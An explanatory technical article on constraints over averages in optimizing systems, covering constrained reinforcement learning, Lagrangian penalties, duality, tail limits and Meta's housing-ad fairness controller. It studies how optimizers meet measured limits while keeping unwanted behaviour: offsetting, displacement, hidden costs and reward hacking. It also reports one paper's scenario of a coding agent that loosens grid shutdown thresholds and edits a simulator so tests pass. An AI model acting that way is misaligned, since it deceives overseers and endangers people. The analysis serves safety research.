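# Constraints on the average output of an optimizing system, and whether the system routes around them

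## What an aggregate constraint is and what it means to route around one

An aggregate constraint is a requirement on a statistic of many outputs, such as an average, a rate or a distribution, rather than on each output. Meta applies one to housing ads in the United States. An auction fills each free ad slot with the ad that has the highest total bid, which combines the value of the impression to the advertiser with a score for the user's experience. In auctions of this kind, the value to the advertiser depends largely on how likely the user is to respond. Such an auction can show a housing ad mostly to women, or mostly to white users, even when the advertiser targeted everyone. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a second mechanism that Meta added to correct this. The mechanism keeps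 a running count of who has seen each ad, by gender and estimated race, compares that mix with the mix of the eligible audience, and changes the ad's bid so that the next impressions narrow the gap.

The auction in this example is an optimizer, meaning a system that selects outputs, or that people train to select them, to score as high as possible on an objective. The second mechanism is a controller. It measures the aggregate, compares it with a target, and adjusts either a penalty or the outputs themselves to close the gap, as a thermostat does with a heater. The quantity that a constraint limits is called the cost, and engineers keep it separate from the reward that the optimizer maximizes. For a warehouse robot, the reward might be parcels moved and the cost might be collisions. For a chatbot, they might be helpfulness and harm.

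The controller works only on the statistic, so the statistic can reach its target without a change in the behaviour that prompted the constraint.

### Limits on every output, limits on an average, and target mixes

Suppose a language model should write only about sports, and half of its texts should mention a female character. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call the first requirement "pointwise" and the second "distributional". Both can be written as a required average score. If a text scores 1 when it is about sports and 0 when it is not, the first requirement is an average of 1.0. No text can score above 1, so a single text about cooking would pull the average below the target, which means every text must be about sports. If a text instead scores 1 when it mentions a female character and 0 when it does not, the second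 requirement is an average of 0.5. That average doesn't determine which texts mention a female character or what the characters do in them.

A target mix can be missed in either direction, while a limit on an average can be broken in only one. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) gives both an average limit and a strict one for problems such as keeping a simulated aircraft clear of obstacles. Let h be a number that is above zero whenever the aircraft breaks the safety condition. The strict version requires h ≤ 0 at every moment of every flight. The average version measures the violation at each moment as h when h is positive and zero otherwise. It adds up the violations over each flight, giving later moments less weight, and requires the expected total across all starting points and flights to stay within an allowance. A policy can therefore satisfy the average version even if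 some flights end in a collision, provided that enough of the others meet the safety condition.

That freedom can come from an allowance above zero or from a cost that can go negative. In some work on language models, harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below it, so a very cautious answer can offset a harmful one in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, one answered at a cost of −10 and the other at +5. The average is −2.5, which is under a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Counting every negative cost as zero raises the average to +2.5, which breaks the limit.

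### The constrained Markov decision process

Much of the research on such limits comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The policy, written π, is the rule that selects an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) explains that the learner is never told the correct action and receives only the reward that follows what it did. A badly designed reward can therefore produce behaviour that maximises reward but is wrong in practice.

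A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second running tally, for cost. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that the current situation contains everything from the past that bears on what happens next.) In the notation of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

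J(π) is the expected sum of rewards over a run under the policy π, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is normally below 1, so later rewards count for less. J_C(π) is the same sum for cost, and d is the limit on that sum.

The constraint is an aggregate one because both quantities are expectations. Without discounting, if each collision has a cost of 1 and d = 0.1, a policy that crashes once in every ten runs complies. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature. Its CMDP keeps the expected cost of overheating below a threshold over many episodes, but the process can still overheat in any one of them.

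### A price during training, a correction afterwards

During training, the constraint usually takes the form of an adjustable penalty. For each unit of cost, the training procedure subtracts an amount λ, the Lagrange multiplier, from the reward. Suppose a shortcut earns a robot 5 points of reward and incurs 1 unit of cost. The shortcut still gains the robot 3 points if λ is 2, but loses it 1 point if λ is 6. The procedure raises λ while the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average is under the limit, so nobody has to guess the right value in advance. Bista calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". Stooke and colleagues treat this as a control problem, in which the cost limit is the setpoint (like the temperature set on a thermostat) and λ is the control input.

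Training penalizes every unit of the constrained quantity equally, wherever it arises, so it favours policies that use the allowance where each unit brings the most reward. Those may be the cases that the people who wrote the constraint cared about most.

A constraint can also be applied after the model, through post-processing, which changes a system's outputs or rankings once the underlying model has scored them, without retraining it. Timmaraju and colleagues classify Meta's mechanism as post-processing, as distinct from pre-processing, which alters the training data, and in-processing, which builds fairness into the training objective. The label can mislead slightly, because Meta used reinforcement learning to train the controller, but the controller changes only the bids, at the end of the ranking process.

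A penalty on cost can also be applied after training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave a language model's weights frozen. In one version of their method, the model drafts several answers to a prompt, and a selector returns the one with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost. They set λ beforehand on a small sample of prompts, looking for the value at which the expected cost just meets its limit, and describe the result as a "shadow price for harmfulness". They warn that the calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and the ones users send. If so, the expected cost could exceed its limit in use even though it met the limit on the sample.

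The meaning of a good aggregate figure depends on where the constraint acts. A training penalty changes the model itself, and the change may or may not persist where nobody is measuring. Post-processing leaves the model unchanged, so the old outputs return when the controller is switched off. Bista draws a similar contrast for safety filters that block individual dangerous actions. A policy trained without the filter may never learn to propose safe actions, while one trained with it may come to depend on it.

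### Forms of routing around

A system routes around a constraint when it meets the limit on the measured aggregate but keeps the behaviour the constraint was meant to change. The term does not imply intent. Optimization searches for the highest-reward policy that satisfies the limit, so if a policy that only matches the number earns more reward than one that changes the behaviour, optimization will tend to settle on the first.

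Offsetting means making up for violations in some cases with unneeded caution in others. For example, a chatbot might refuse harmless medical questions, and the low harm scores for those refusals would offset dangerous answers elsewhere in the average. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

In displacement, the unwanted behaviour moves to cases, groups or forms that the measurement does not cover. For example, Meta's published results include only ads with at least 300 impressions, so a skew could in principle concentrate in ads with fewer.

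A system can also meet its target by exploiting errors in the measurement. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and a controller that uses these estimates could correct the estimated racial mix partly by reaching people whose race is misclassified. The results of Timmaraju and colleagues don't show that either of these things happened at Meta, but either could make the measured figure differ from the actual outcome.

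Levelling down closes a gap between two groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. This counts as routing around the constraint only if the constraint was meant to improve service for the worse-served group, rather than to achieve equality itself.

### The model, the organisation and the wording of the target

When a system meets a target average without changing the behaviour the target was meant to change, the problem may lie in the trained model, because training produced a policy that meets the average but behaves wrongly in individual cases. The remedy is then technical, such as a different penalty or a constraint that gives no credit for excess caution.

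The organisation that runs the system can produce the same result without any learning, because it decides which cases count, what the threshold is, how long the averaging window lasts and which results to publish. Changing the training algorithm would not stop a company from using these choices to route around a target, but outside scrutiny might.

Sometimes neither has evaded anything, because the wording of the target already permits the behaviour. The model in the two-prompt example satisfies its constraint as written. Meta's target raises the same issue on a larger scale, because the eligible audience depends on the advertiser's own targeting. Meta's policies restrict that targeting, but it still reflects advertisers' preferences, as Timmaraju and colleagues acknowledge. If an ad's targeting favours one group, the target mix does too, and even a perfect controller would reproduce that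 skew unless the target were rewritten.

These explanations are easy to confuse from outside because they all produce a figure that meets the target. It seems sensible to check the wording first, because if the stated constraint allows the outcome, there is no need to assume that the model or the company did anything unusual.

### Telling a changed behaviour from a matched number

The easiest check is to look at the spread of costs behind the average. Bista lists several figures to report alongside mean cost, including the share of episodes or steps with a violation and the severity of the worst violation. Peng and colleagues started from a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training against the average did not improve safety, because the average already met the limit. Training against a cost with the negative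 credit removed did reduce the number of unsafe answers. Counting violations reveals when low costs offset high ones, but it does little to catch measurement errors, because the count normally relies on the same cost model as the average.

To check whether a system is exploiting measurement errors, an investigator needs a second instrument, such as human judges in place of a learned harm score, or people's own statements of their race in place of an estimate. If the second instrument gives a similar figure, it is much less likely that the system exploited errors in the first.

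Displacement can be detected with an off-metric test, which checks the constrained system on something that the constraint does not measure but that is related to its purpose. For example, if a controller covers only housing ads, one could check whether the audience for job ads became more skewed after the controller was introduced. An increase would be evidence of displacement, but finding no increase would not rule out displacement in areas that were not tested.

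As a further check, Bista suggests logging how often a safety filter has to modify the policy's proposed action and seeing whether that rate falls during training. A falling rate suggests that the policy has begun to propose acceptable actions by itself, while a steady rate suggests that it still relies on the filter. The same log would be useful for a controller that corrects an average.

A system that reverts when its controller is turned off has not necessarily routed around the constraint. If Meta's constraint is meant to ensure that eligible people of every group see housing ads, a controller that achieves this every day has changed the behaviour that matters, whatever the ranking model beneath it would do alone. But the same controller has not fixed the problem if the constraint is meant to produce a ranking model that no longer treats the groups differently. Measurement can't settle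 which purpose is right, and many disagreements about whether a constraint "worked" are disagreements about its purpose.

Different kinds of evidence allow different subsets of these checks. A mathematical proof can establish what a constraint permits under stated assumptions, but not which of the permitted policies a real training run will reach. In a simulated benchmark, the software records every collision, so researchers know the true value of the constrained quantity. Benchmarks are therefore good for testing whether a limit holds steady, but poor for studying measurement errors, which hardly arise there. Experiments on language models and classifiers let researchers vary one factor at a time, including the strength of the optimizer, but they often use another model to score the constrained quantity, and the scores include that model's mistakes.

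Operators have real users and internal data that outsiders can't see, but they also choose the metric and decide what to publish. Independent auditors have the great advantage of choosing their own measure, but they usually work from outside, with small samples and no way to switch the controller off. They can therefore find a discrepancy between the reported figure and what users experience without being able to tell whether the model, the organisation or the target caused it.

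## Theory: what a limit on an average leaves free

Suppose a system faces the same choice many times. A safe action earns a reward of 1 at no cost, a risky one earns 3 at a cost of 10, and the average cost may not exceed 2. If the system takes the risky action in a share p of cases, its average reward is 1 + 2p and its average cost is 10p. Reward rises with p, but the limit caps p at 0.2, so the best policy that complies takes the risky action 20% of the time and earns an average reward of 1.4.

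That case can be solved without a theory, but with thousands of different situations the answer is no longer obvious, and engineers find it by adjusting the multiplier λ. The mathematical results on whether this leads to the best compliant policy are largely reassuring. The problem is that many kinds of behaviour comply with the limit.

### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the reward:

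L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

This form comes from imagining an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ indefinitely. If the policy complies, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward J. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the compliant policy with the highest J.

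Duality reverses the order of play. The opponent names λ first, and the optimizer then finds the policy with the highest L. Call that highest value g(λ). In the example,

L = 1 + 2p − λ(10p − 2) = 1 + 2λ + p(2 − 10λ).

When λ is below 0.2, the last bracket is positive, so the optimizer always takes the risky action and g(λ) = 3 − 8λ. When λ is above 0.2, it never does, and g(λ) = 1 + 2λ. The two lines cross at λ = 0.2, where g has its minimum, 1.4, which equals the reward of the best compliant policy.

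Weak duality means that g cannot fall below the best compliant reward, because a compliant policy's L is always at least as high as its J. The lowest value of g can still lie above that reward, and the difference is the duality gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the textbook result that the gap is zero if the problem is convex and at least one solution meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The multiplier λ is then the rate at which the best compliant reward rises as the limit is loosened. In the example, raising the allowance from 2 to 3 lets the risky share rise to 30% and the reward rise by 0.2 to 1.6, so λ is 0.2.

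### The zero duality gap theorem

Reinforcement learning doesn't meet the textbook conditions for a zero duality gap, because its problems are not convex in the policy. A robot's choice at the first junction changes which situations it meets later, so averaging two policies junction by junction does not average their rewards. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero anyway.

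The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure ρ(s, a), the discounted share of time the policy spends in situation s taking action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are exactly the average of theirs. If the first two are the best policies under cost limits of 2 and 4, the third meets a limit of 3, and its reward is halfway between theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, and it is a classical result that concavity and Slater's condition together give a gap of zero.

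The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy satisfies the limits with room to spare, and that policies can use any probability distribution over actions. A neural network has less freedom. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can imitate every policy to within an error ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the error by 100. They also concede that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, and so cannot imitate every policy.

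This helps the penalty method, which has to find only one number per constraint. Since g is convex in λ, simple descent finds its lowest point if the algorithm can solve the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for each value of λ it tries. Paternain and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the short route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved each step exactly, the gap effectively vanished. With approximate learning steps, the gap shrank more slowly, and with very coarse policies the agent never learned the task.

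The theorem also assumes a fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is not zero when the limit must hold across a range of possible environments. The gap returns to zero when the range is reduced to a single environment. A team that trains in a simulator and deploys elsewhere is closer to the case with a range of environments.

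### Many policies at the right price

A zero duality gap means that the multiplier λ gives the right reward, but not necessarily the right policy. At λ = 0.2, the risky action is worth 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 after the penalty, the same as the safe one. Every mix of the two therefore has the same score, including the policy that always takes the risky action and has an average cost of 10.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is no quirk of a two-action problem. In their example an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third, which lies between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves it. No fixed prices single out that solution. If both are below 1, the agent neglects its duties, and if one is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that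 region for ever. If both equal 1, all policies tie. Their remedy is to keep adjusting the prices while the system is in use, so that it switches between policies that are each wrong and complies on average over time. (Such switching during training is one source of the oscillation that engineers try to damp.)

The tie exists because the best compliant policy has to randomize. In the original example, a deterministic policy, which always does the same thing in the same situation, can either always choose the safe option, for a reward of 1, or always choose the risky one, which breaks the limit. Only a mixture of the two reaches 1.4. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves, for a problem with a single limit, that a mixture of at most two deterministic policies is enough. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) restates a result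 of Feinberg and Rothblum that W + 1 policies are enough for W limits. A single weighted random draw at the start can choose among them.

A company could comply by giving every customer the risky action one time in five, or by drawing lots once and giving a fifth of its customers the risky action every time. Both arrangements satisfy the constraint, with an average reward of 1.4 and an average cost of 2, but the second puts all the risk on the same fifth of customers.

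Often the optimizer doesn't need a lottery. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) shows that a deterministic optimal policy exists when situations vary so finely that no single one has positive probability. The optimizer can then choose by small differences between cases instead of at random. Suppose the extra reward from the risky action ranges evenly from 0 to 4 across cases, with the same average of 2 as before. The optimizer takes the risky action in the fifth of cases where the gain is above 3.2, and its average reward rises from 1.4 to 1.72. If those cases come mainly from one neighbourhood or one type of patient, that group bears most of the harm, even though the average cost is still 2.

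An expected-cost limit restricts one linear function of the occupation measure, which describes how often the system takes each action in each situation. The larger the problem, the smaller the share of possible variation this removes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the number of independent directions in which these frequencies can vary, which is 300 for a world with 100 situations and four actions in each. A binding limit removes one of those directions, and the optimizer picks whatever has the most reward within the other 299.

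### A cost that the measurement misses

So far the measured cost has equaled the true cost. If we add a third action with a reward of 2.5, a true cost of 10 and a measured cost of 0, the optimizer stops using the safe action, because the new one has the same measured cost and a higher reward. It still uses the risky action in 20% of cases, and it uses the new action in the other 80%. The average reward is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.6. The average measured cost is 2, which is the limit, and the average true cost is 10.

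With no constraint, the system would always take the risky action, for a reward of 3 and a true cost of 10. The constraint has therefore reduced the reward by 0.4 and prevented no harm. The multiplier has fallen from 0.2 to 0.05, because giving up the risky action now loses only 0.5 of reward per 10 units of cost. An operator watching the multiplier would conclude that compliance had become easier for the system.

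*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) argues that separating reward from cost stops agents from exploiting the reward function through harmful behaviour. This is true of any harm the cost function records, but if the cost function omits a harm, the agent can exploit that omission instead of a flaw in the reward function.

Costs can stay hidden even when the metric is well designed. Many algorithms learn to predict future cost, and an optimizer that selects actions with low predicted cost will favour those whose cost is underestimated. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) compares such predictions with the average cost over 1,000 simulated episodes and reports that correcting the underestimates improves compliance. Adding a flat safety margin to every prediction worked less well, and a margin of 5 led to more violations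 than a margin of 3.

### When a stronger search makes the result worse

A weak optimizer that doesn't find the hidden-cost action stays at a reward of 1.4 and a true cost of 2. A stronger one finds it and raises the true cost to 10. In general, for a stronger optimizer to raise the true cost, the action it newly finds must have a higher reward, after the charge for its measured cost, than the actions in use, and a higher true cost than the action it replaces.

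The gain in reward can be tiny. If the hidden-cost action had earned 1.01 instead of 2.5, it would still have completely replaced the safe action, raising average reward from 1.4 to 1.408 and true cost from 2 to 10.

An optimizer of middling strength falls in between. Suppose its odds of choosing an action grow exponentially with the reward, one of the ways Karwowski and colleagues model optimization pressure. The limit still holds the risky action at 20%. The remaining 80% divides between the safe action and the hidden-cost action in the ratio 1 to e^(1.5β), where 1.5 is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the optimization. The true cost is 6 at β = 0, about 8.5 at β = 1 and about 9.9 at β = 3, while the measured cost stays at 2.

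The same condition shows when more search helps. If the optimizer finds a fourth action with a reward of 2.8 and no cost of any kind, that action replaces the hidden-cost action, the reward rises to 2.84, and the true cost returns to 2. Whether a stronger search does harm therefore depends on which actions remain to be found, and nobody can determine that from the measured figures.

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric account of the harmful case. They treat all achievable frequencies of behaviour as a many-sided solid, and the proxy reward and the true reward as two directions in it. If the angle between the directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises the true reward too. When the path hits a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true reward may then fall. Their experiments had no cost limit, but one would add another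 flat face to the solid. An optimizer that reached this face would move along it in whatever direction increased the proxy reward without changing the measured cost.

Such declines are common but not the norm. Across 30,400 data points from small simulated worlds, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Given a bound on the angle, stopping early enough to rule out any fall worked every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

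### Objectives that omit attributes

The best-known theorem on this subject makes the danger look much more general. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L attributes, all of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. A robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an included attribute and score better.

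Their main theorem is that, under two conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's overall utility below any given level. The first condition is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The result holds for every optimization algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible proxy score.

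In this model, a cost limit is a floor that protects the one attribute it measures. The two-line argument still applies to an attribute that appears in neither the reward nor the measured cost. If lowering that attribute frees resources for reward and leaves measured cost unchanged, the optimizer lowers it, as it does when it takes the hidden-cost action.

How much of the theorem holds outside the model depends on its assumptions, especially the one about how far an attribute can fall. In the paper's illustration, a recommendation system balances ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the first two brings each to about 7.07 and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is real but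 limited. It is also limited in the two-action example, where true cost cannot exceed 10 no matter how effective the search is.

The model also assumes that neglecting an unmentioned attribute always brings some gain, because each one uses resources that could go toward the proxy instead. If the most rewarding action happens to be harmless, optimization does not damage those attributes. Finally, the model assumes that the proxy never changes and the optimizer never stops early. In practice, companies revise their metrics and training runs end, though either may happen too late.

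*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information a fixed score for outcomes must contain to be safe for an agent to maximize. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, so recorded outages fall, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Under the paper's conditions, a safe score must contain at least some base amount of information divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. If that chance is one in a million, the score must contain at least a million times the base amount.

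The theorem's main assumption, a severe one, is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad tells us nothing about a similar blackout. Real harm scores are useful because they generalize across similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues partly answer this with a version that groups similar outcomes together, though the groups remain independent of one another. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a level of optimization at which the agent does better than an uninformed one. The law does not guarantee that anyone can find that level.

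### Limits on the tail of the distribution

One response is to constrain the worst outcomes instead of the average, using conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a cost X that varies continuously, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines CVaR as the mean of X over the share α of outcomes with the highest cost.

In the original example, a CVaR limit of 2 on the worst tenth of decisions allows at most a fifth of that tenth to be risky. The risky share of all decisions therefore falls from 20% to 2%, and the reward falls from 1.4 to 1.04.

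The result depends heavily on the unit over which the tail is taken. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the tail of an episode's total cost, on the grounds that a limit on expected cost ignores tail risk. Suppose each episode contains 100 independent decisions, and their average cost across the worst tenth of episodes is again limited to 2. Good and bad luck largely cancel within an episode, so the system can take the risky action about 14% of the time, for a reward near 1.28. A tail limit on episodes does rule out the lottery in which a fifth of customers always get the risky action, because their episodes would fill the worst tenth.

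*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) rewrites limits of this type as ordinary expectations using an auxiliary threshold. Once that threshold is fixed, the theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies and the duality gap is zero, but finding the right threshold requires an additional search.

Scarce data are a bigger problem, because only ten out of 10,000 episodes fall in the worst thousandth. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates the far tail from less extreme observations. The limit's reliability then depends on how accurate the extrapolation is.

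A related approach, known as a value-at-risk limit, caps the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) enforces this cap with an inequality that needs only the mean and variance of the cost. The inequality is conservative. To guarantee a probability of at most 5%, it requires a mean about 4.4 standard deviations below the threshold, while about 1.6 would be enough for a normal distribution.

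None of these limits constrains hidden costs. Under the strict tail limit on decisions, the optimizer would use the risky action 2% of the time and the hidden-cost action the other 98%. The reward would be 2.51 and the true cost 10, as before.

### Limits on every case

A limit on every decision forbids the risky action and reduces the reward to 1. Low-cost decisions can then no longer offset high-cost ones, and no group can bear a concentrated share of the measured harm. But such a limit may be impossible for any policy to meet. If the safe action had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cost of 10, its average cost would be only 0.01, but no policy could keep every decision under the limit.

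Milder versions apply to each run or each point in a run. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues in which the system tracks its remaining budget and receives a reward of minus infinity once it exceeds that budget. Compliance must then hold in practically every run. The paper's own method uses a bounded penalty, because its performance guarantees depend on one. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the limit again after every possible history, so a system cannot offset a dangerous plan now with safe paths it might have taken earlier. Under that rule a deterministic policy can be optimal, because each policy in a mixture would have to comply by itself.

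Replacing the limit with a penalty works less well when the limit applies to the highest cost reached in a run. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show that a duality gap can then appear even when Slater's condition holds. In their example, an agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak cost may not exceed 0.4. If the agent uses the same probabilities at every step, it must stop with a probability of at least 0.2, and its best total discounted reward is about 25.7. The dual problem gives 64.8.

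The figure of 64.8 is the reward of an agent that randomizes once, before the run begins, and then continues forever in 80% of runs and stops at once in the other 20%. Its expected peak cost is still 0.4. So the gap in this example comes from requiring the same odds at every step, and the policy that closes it exceeds a peak of 0.4 in 80% of runs. If no run may exceed 0.4, the agent has to stop immediately and gets a reward of 4. A constraint on peak cost therefore guarantees little about any single run if it limits only the average of the peaks.

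### Measuring more

Only better measurement addresses the hidden cost directly, and partial improvements can help less than expected. The following table shows how the outcome of the three-action example changes as the measured cost of the hidden-cost action rises towards its true value of 10.

| Measured cost of the hidden-cost action | Best policy | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% risky, 80% hidden-cost | 2.6 | 10 |
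| 2 | 100% hidden-cost | 2.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 40% hidden-cost, 60% safe | 1.6 | 4 |
| above 7.5 | 20% risky, 80% safe | 1.4 | 2 |

Recording a fifth of the hidden harm makes no difference to true cost. The instrument has to record more than three quarters of it before the constraint works as intended. These thresholds are specific to this example, but in general the system keeps using an action as long as its reward justifies the recorded cost.

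Each additional limit also narrows the set of compliant policies, so the best measured reward falls or stays the same. With enough limits, there may be no policy that satisfies them all, or none that does so with the slack Slater's condition requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that adding attributes doesn't remove the eventual loss while any attribute is still missing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The first is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute that the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. They admit that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is to revise the proxy regularly. At each revision, people choose the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one uses. If the robot wastes no resources, utility then rises as long as the world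 stays close to its state at the last revision. This works only if people know which attributes currently matter most and the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to revise the proxy in time.

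## Theory: why an adaptive penalty overshoots and oscillates

A training procedure has to find the right price for a unit of cost, which is 0.2 in the two-action example, by trial. After every round it measures the average cost J_C and corrects λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)).

K sets the size of the correction. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus K times the sum of every excess J_C − d so far. Control engineers call this integral control, because λ depends on the accumulated error. As far as Stooke and colleagues know, they were the first to add other terms from control theory to the update of a learned multiplier.

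The running total guarantees that the average excess over T rounds is at most (λ_T − λ_0)/(KT), where λ_0 and λ_T are the first and last values of the multiplier. If λ stays within bounds, this shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the average cost over all of training meets the limit. But λ starts to fall only after the cost has dropped below the limit. The penalty is therefore at its peak when the cost first gets back down to the limit, and the cost keeps falling.

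### One risky step, four safe ones

Suppose K is 0.01, λ starts at 0.01, and the optimizer always picks the better action at the current λ. A risky step exceeds the limit by 8 and adds 0.08 to λ, while a safe step falls 2 below it and subtracts 0.02.

The optimizer takes the risky action when λ is 0.01, 0.09 and 0.17, which raises λ to 0.25. The safe action now scores better, so λ falls through 0.23 and 0.21 to 0.19, where the risky action scores better again. One risky step then raises λ to 0.27, four safe steps bring it back to 0.19, and this cycle repeats forever.

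Over each cycle the average cost is exactly 2 and the average reward exactly 1.4, the best that any compliant policy can achieve, but each individual step costs either 10 or 0. An engineer who stops training at a random moment has a one in five chance of getting a policy that always takes the risky action, with an average cost of 10. Otherwise the policy never takes it and earns 0.4 less reward than the constraint allows. A smaller K doesn't help. At K = 0.001, λ moves in steps a tenth as large, but the optimizer still ends up alternating one risky step with four safe ones.

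### Error cancellation

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this problem "error cancellation", a term from earlier work by Efroni and colleagues. The usual guarantees limit the plain sum of the excesses over training, so a very safe round makes up for an unsafe one. In the cycle above, that sum is 8 − 4 × 2 = 0. If only the positive excesses count, the sum grows by 8 every five steps without end. Müller and colleagues call the plain sum the weak measure and the sum of positive excesses the strong one.

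The weak guarantee can also be read as applying to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random and uses it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this requires storing every intermediate policy, and that the limit then holds only on average over the random draw. In the two-action example, the mixture policy is the lottery that gives a fifth of customers the risky action every time.

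Müller and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice, using small random worlds with five situations, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and constraint conflicted. The standard method kept breaking the limit throughout the runs. Changing its learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller. Yet it scored better than their corrected method on the weak measure, so a team that tracked only the running average would have kept the standard method, which was repeatedly unsafe.

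This is offsetting across time instead of across cases. The update rule produces it even when the cost measure has no flaws and the optimizer is simple.

### A weight on a spring

The optimizer in the example jumps straight to the best action. A neural network changes gradually, and this causes swings of a second kind. Stooke and colleagues follow an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988, which treats training as continuous motion. Let x stand for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the loss (low when reward is high) and g(x) for the excess cost, which should be zero. Then

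ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg(x).

A dot marks a rate of change over time, ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase, and α does the job of K. Differentiating the first equation once more gives two terms. The gradients change as x moves, which contributes −(∇²f + λ∇²g)ẋ, and the multiplier changes too, which contributes −λ̇∇g, or −αg∇g. Together:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

A weight on a spring obeys an equation of the same form. The last term pulls x back towards the constraint, and Aẋ acts as friction. The damping matrix A consists of second derivatives of the loss and the cost, so the friction comes entirely from their curvature. Platt and Barr showed that if A is positive definite, so that friction resists motion in every direction, the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint, though it may swing back and forth on the way.

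With a single parameter, an excess cost of g(x) = x and a loss with curvature a, the equation becomes ẍ + aẋ + αx = 0. If a is zero, the oscillations never die out. The excess cost follows cos(√α·t), and the multiplier's deviation from its correct value follows √α·sin(√α·t), a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues saw this 90-degree lag in their training curves and recognized it as a sign of a badly tuned integral controller.

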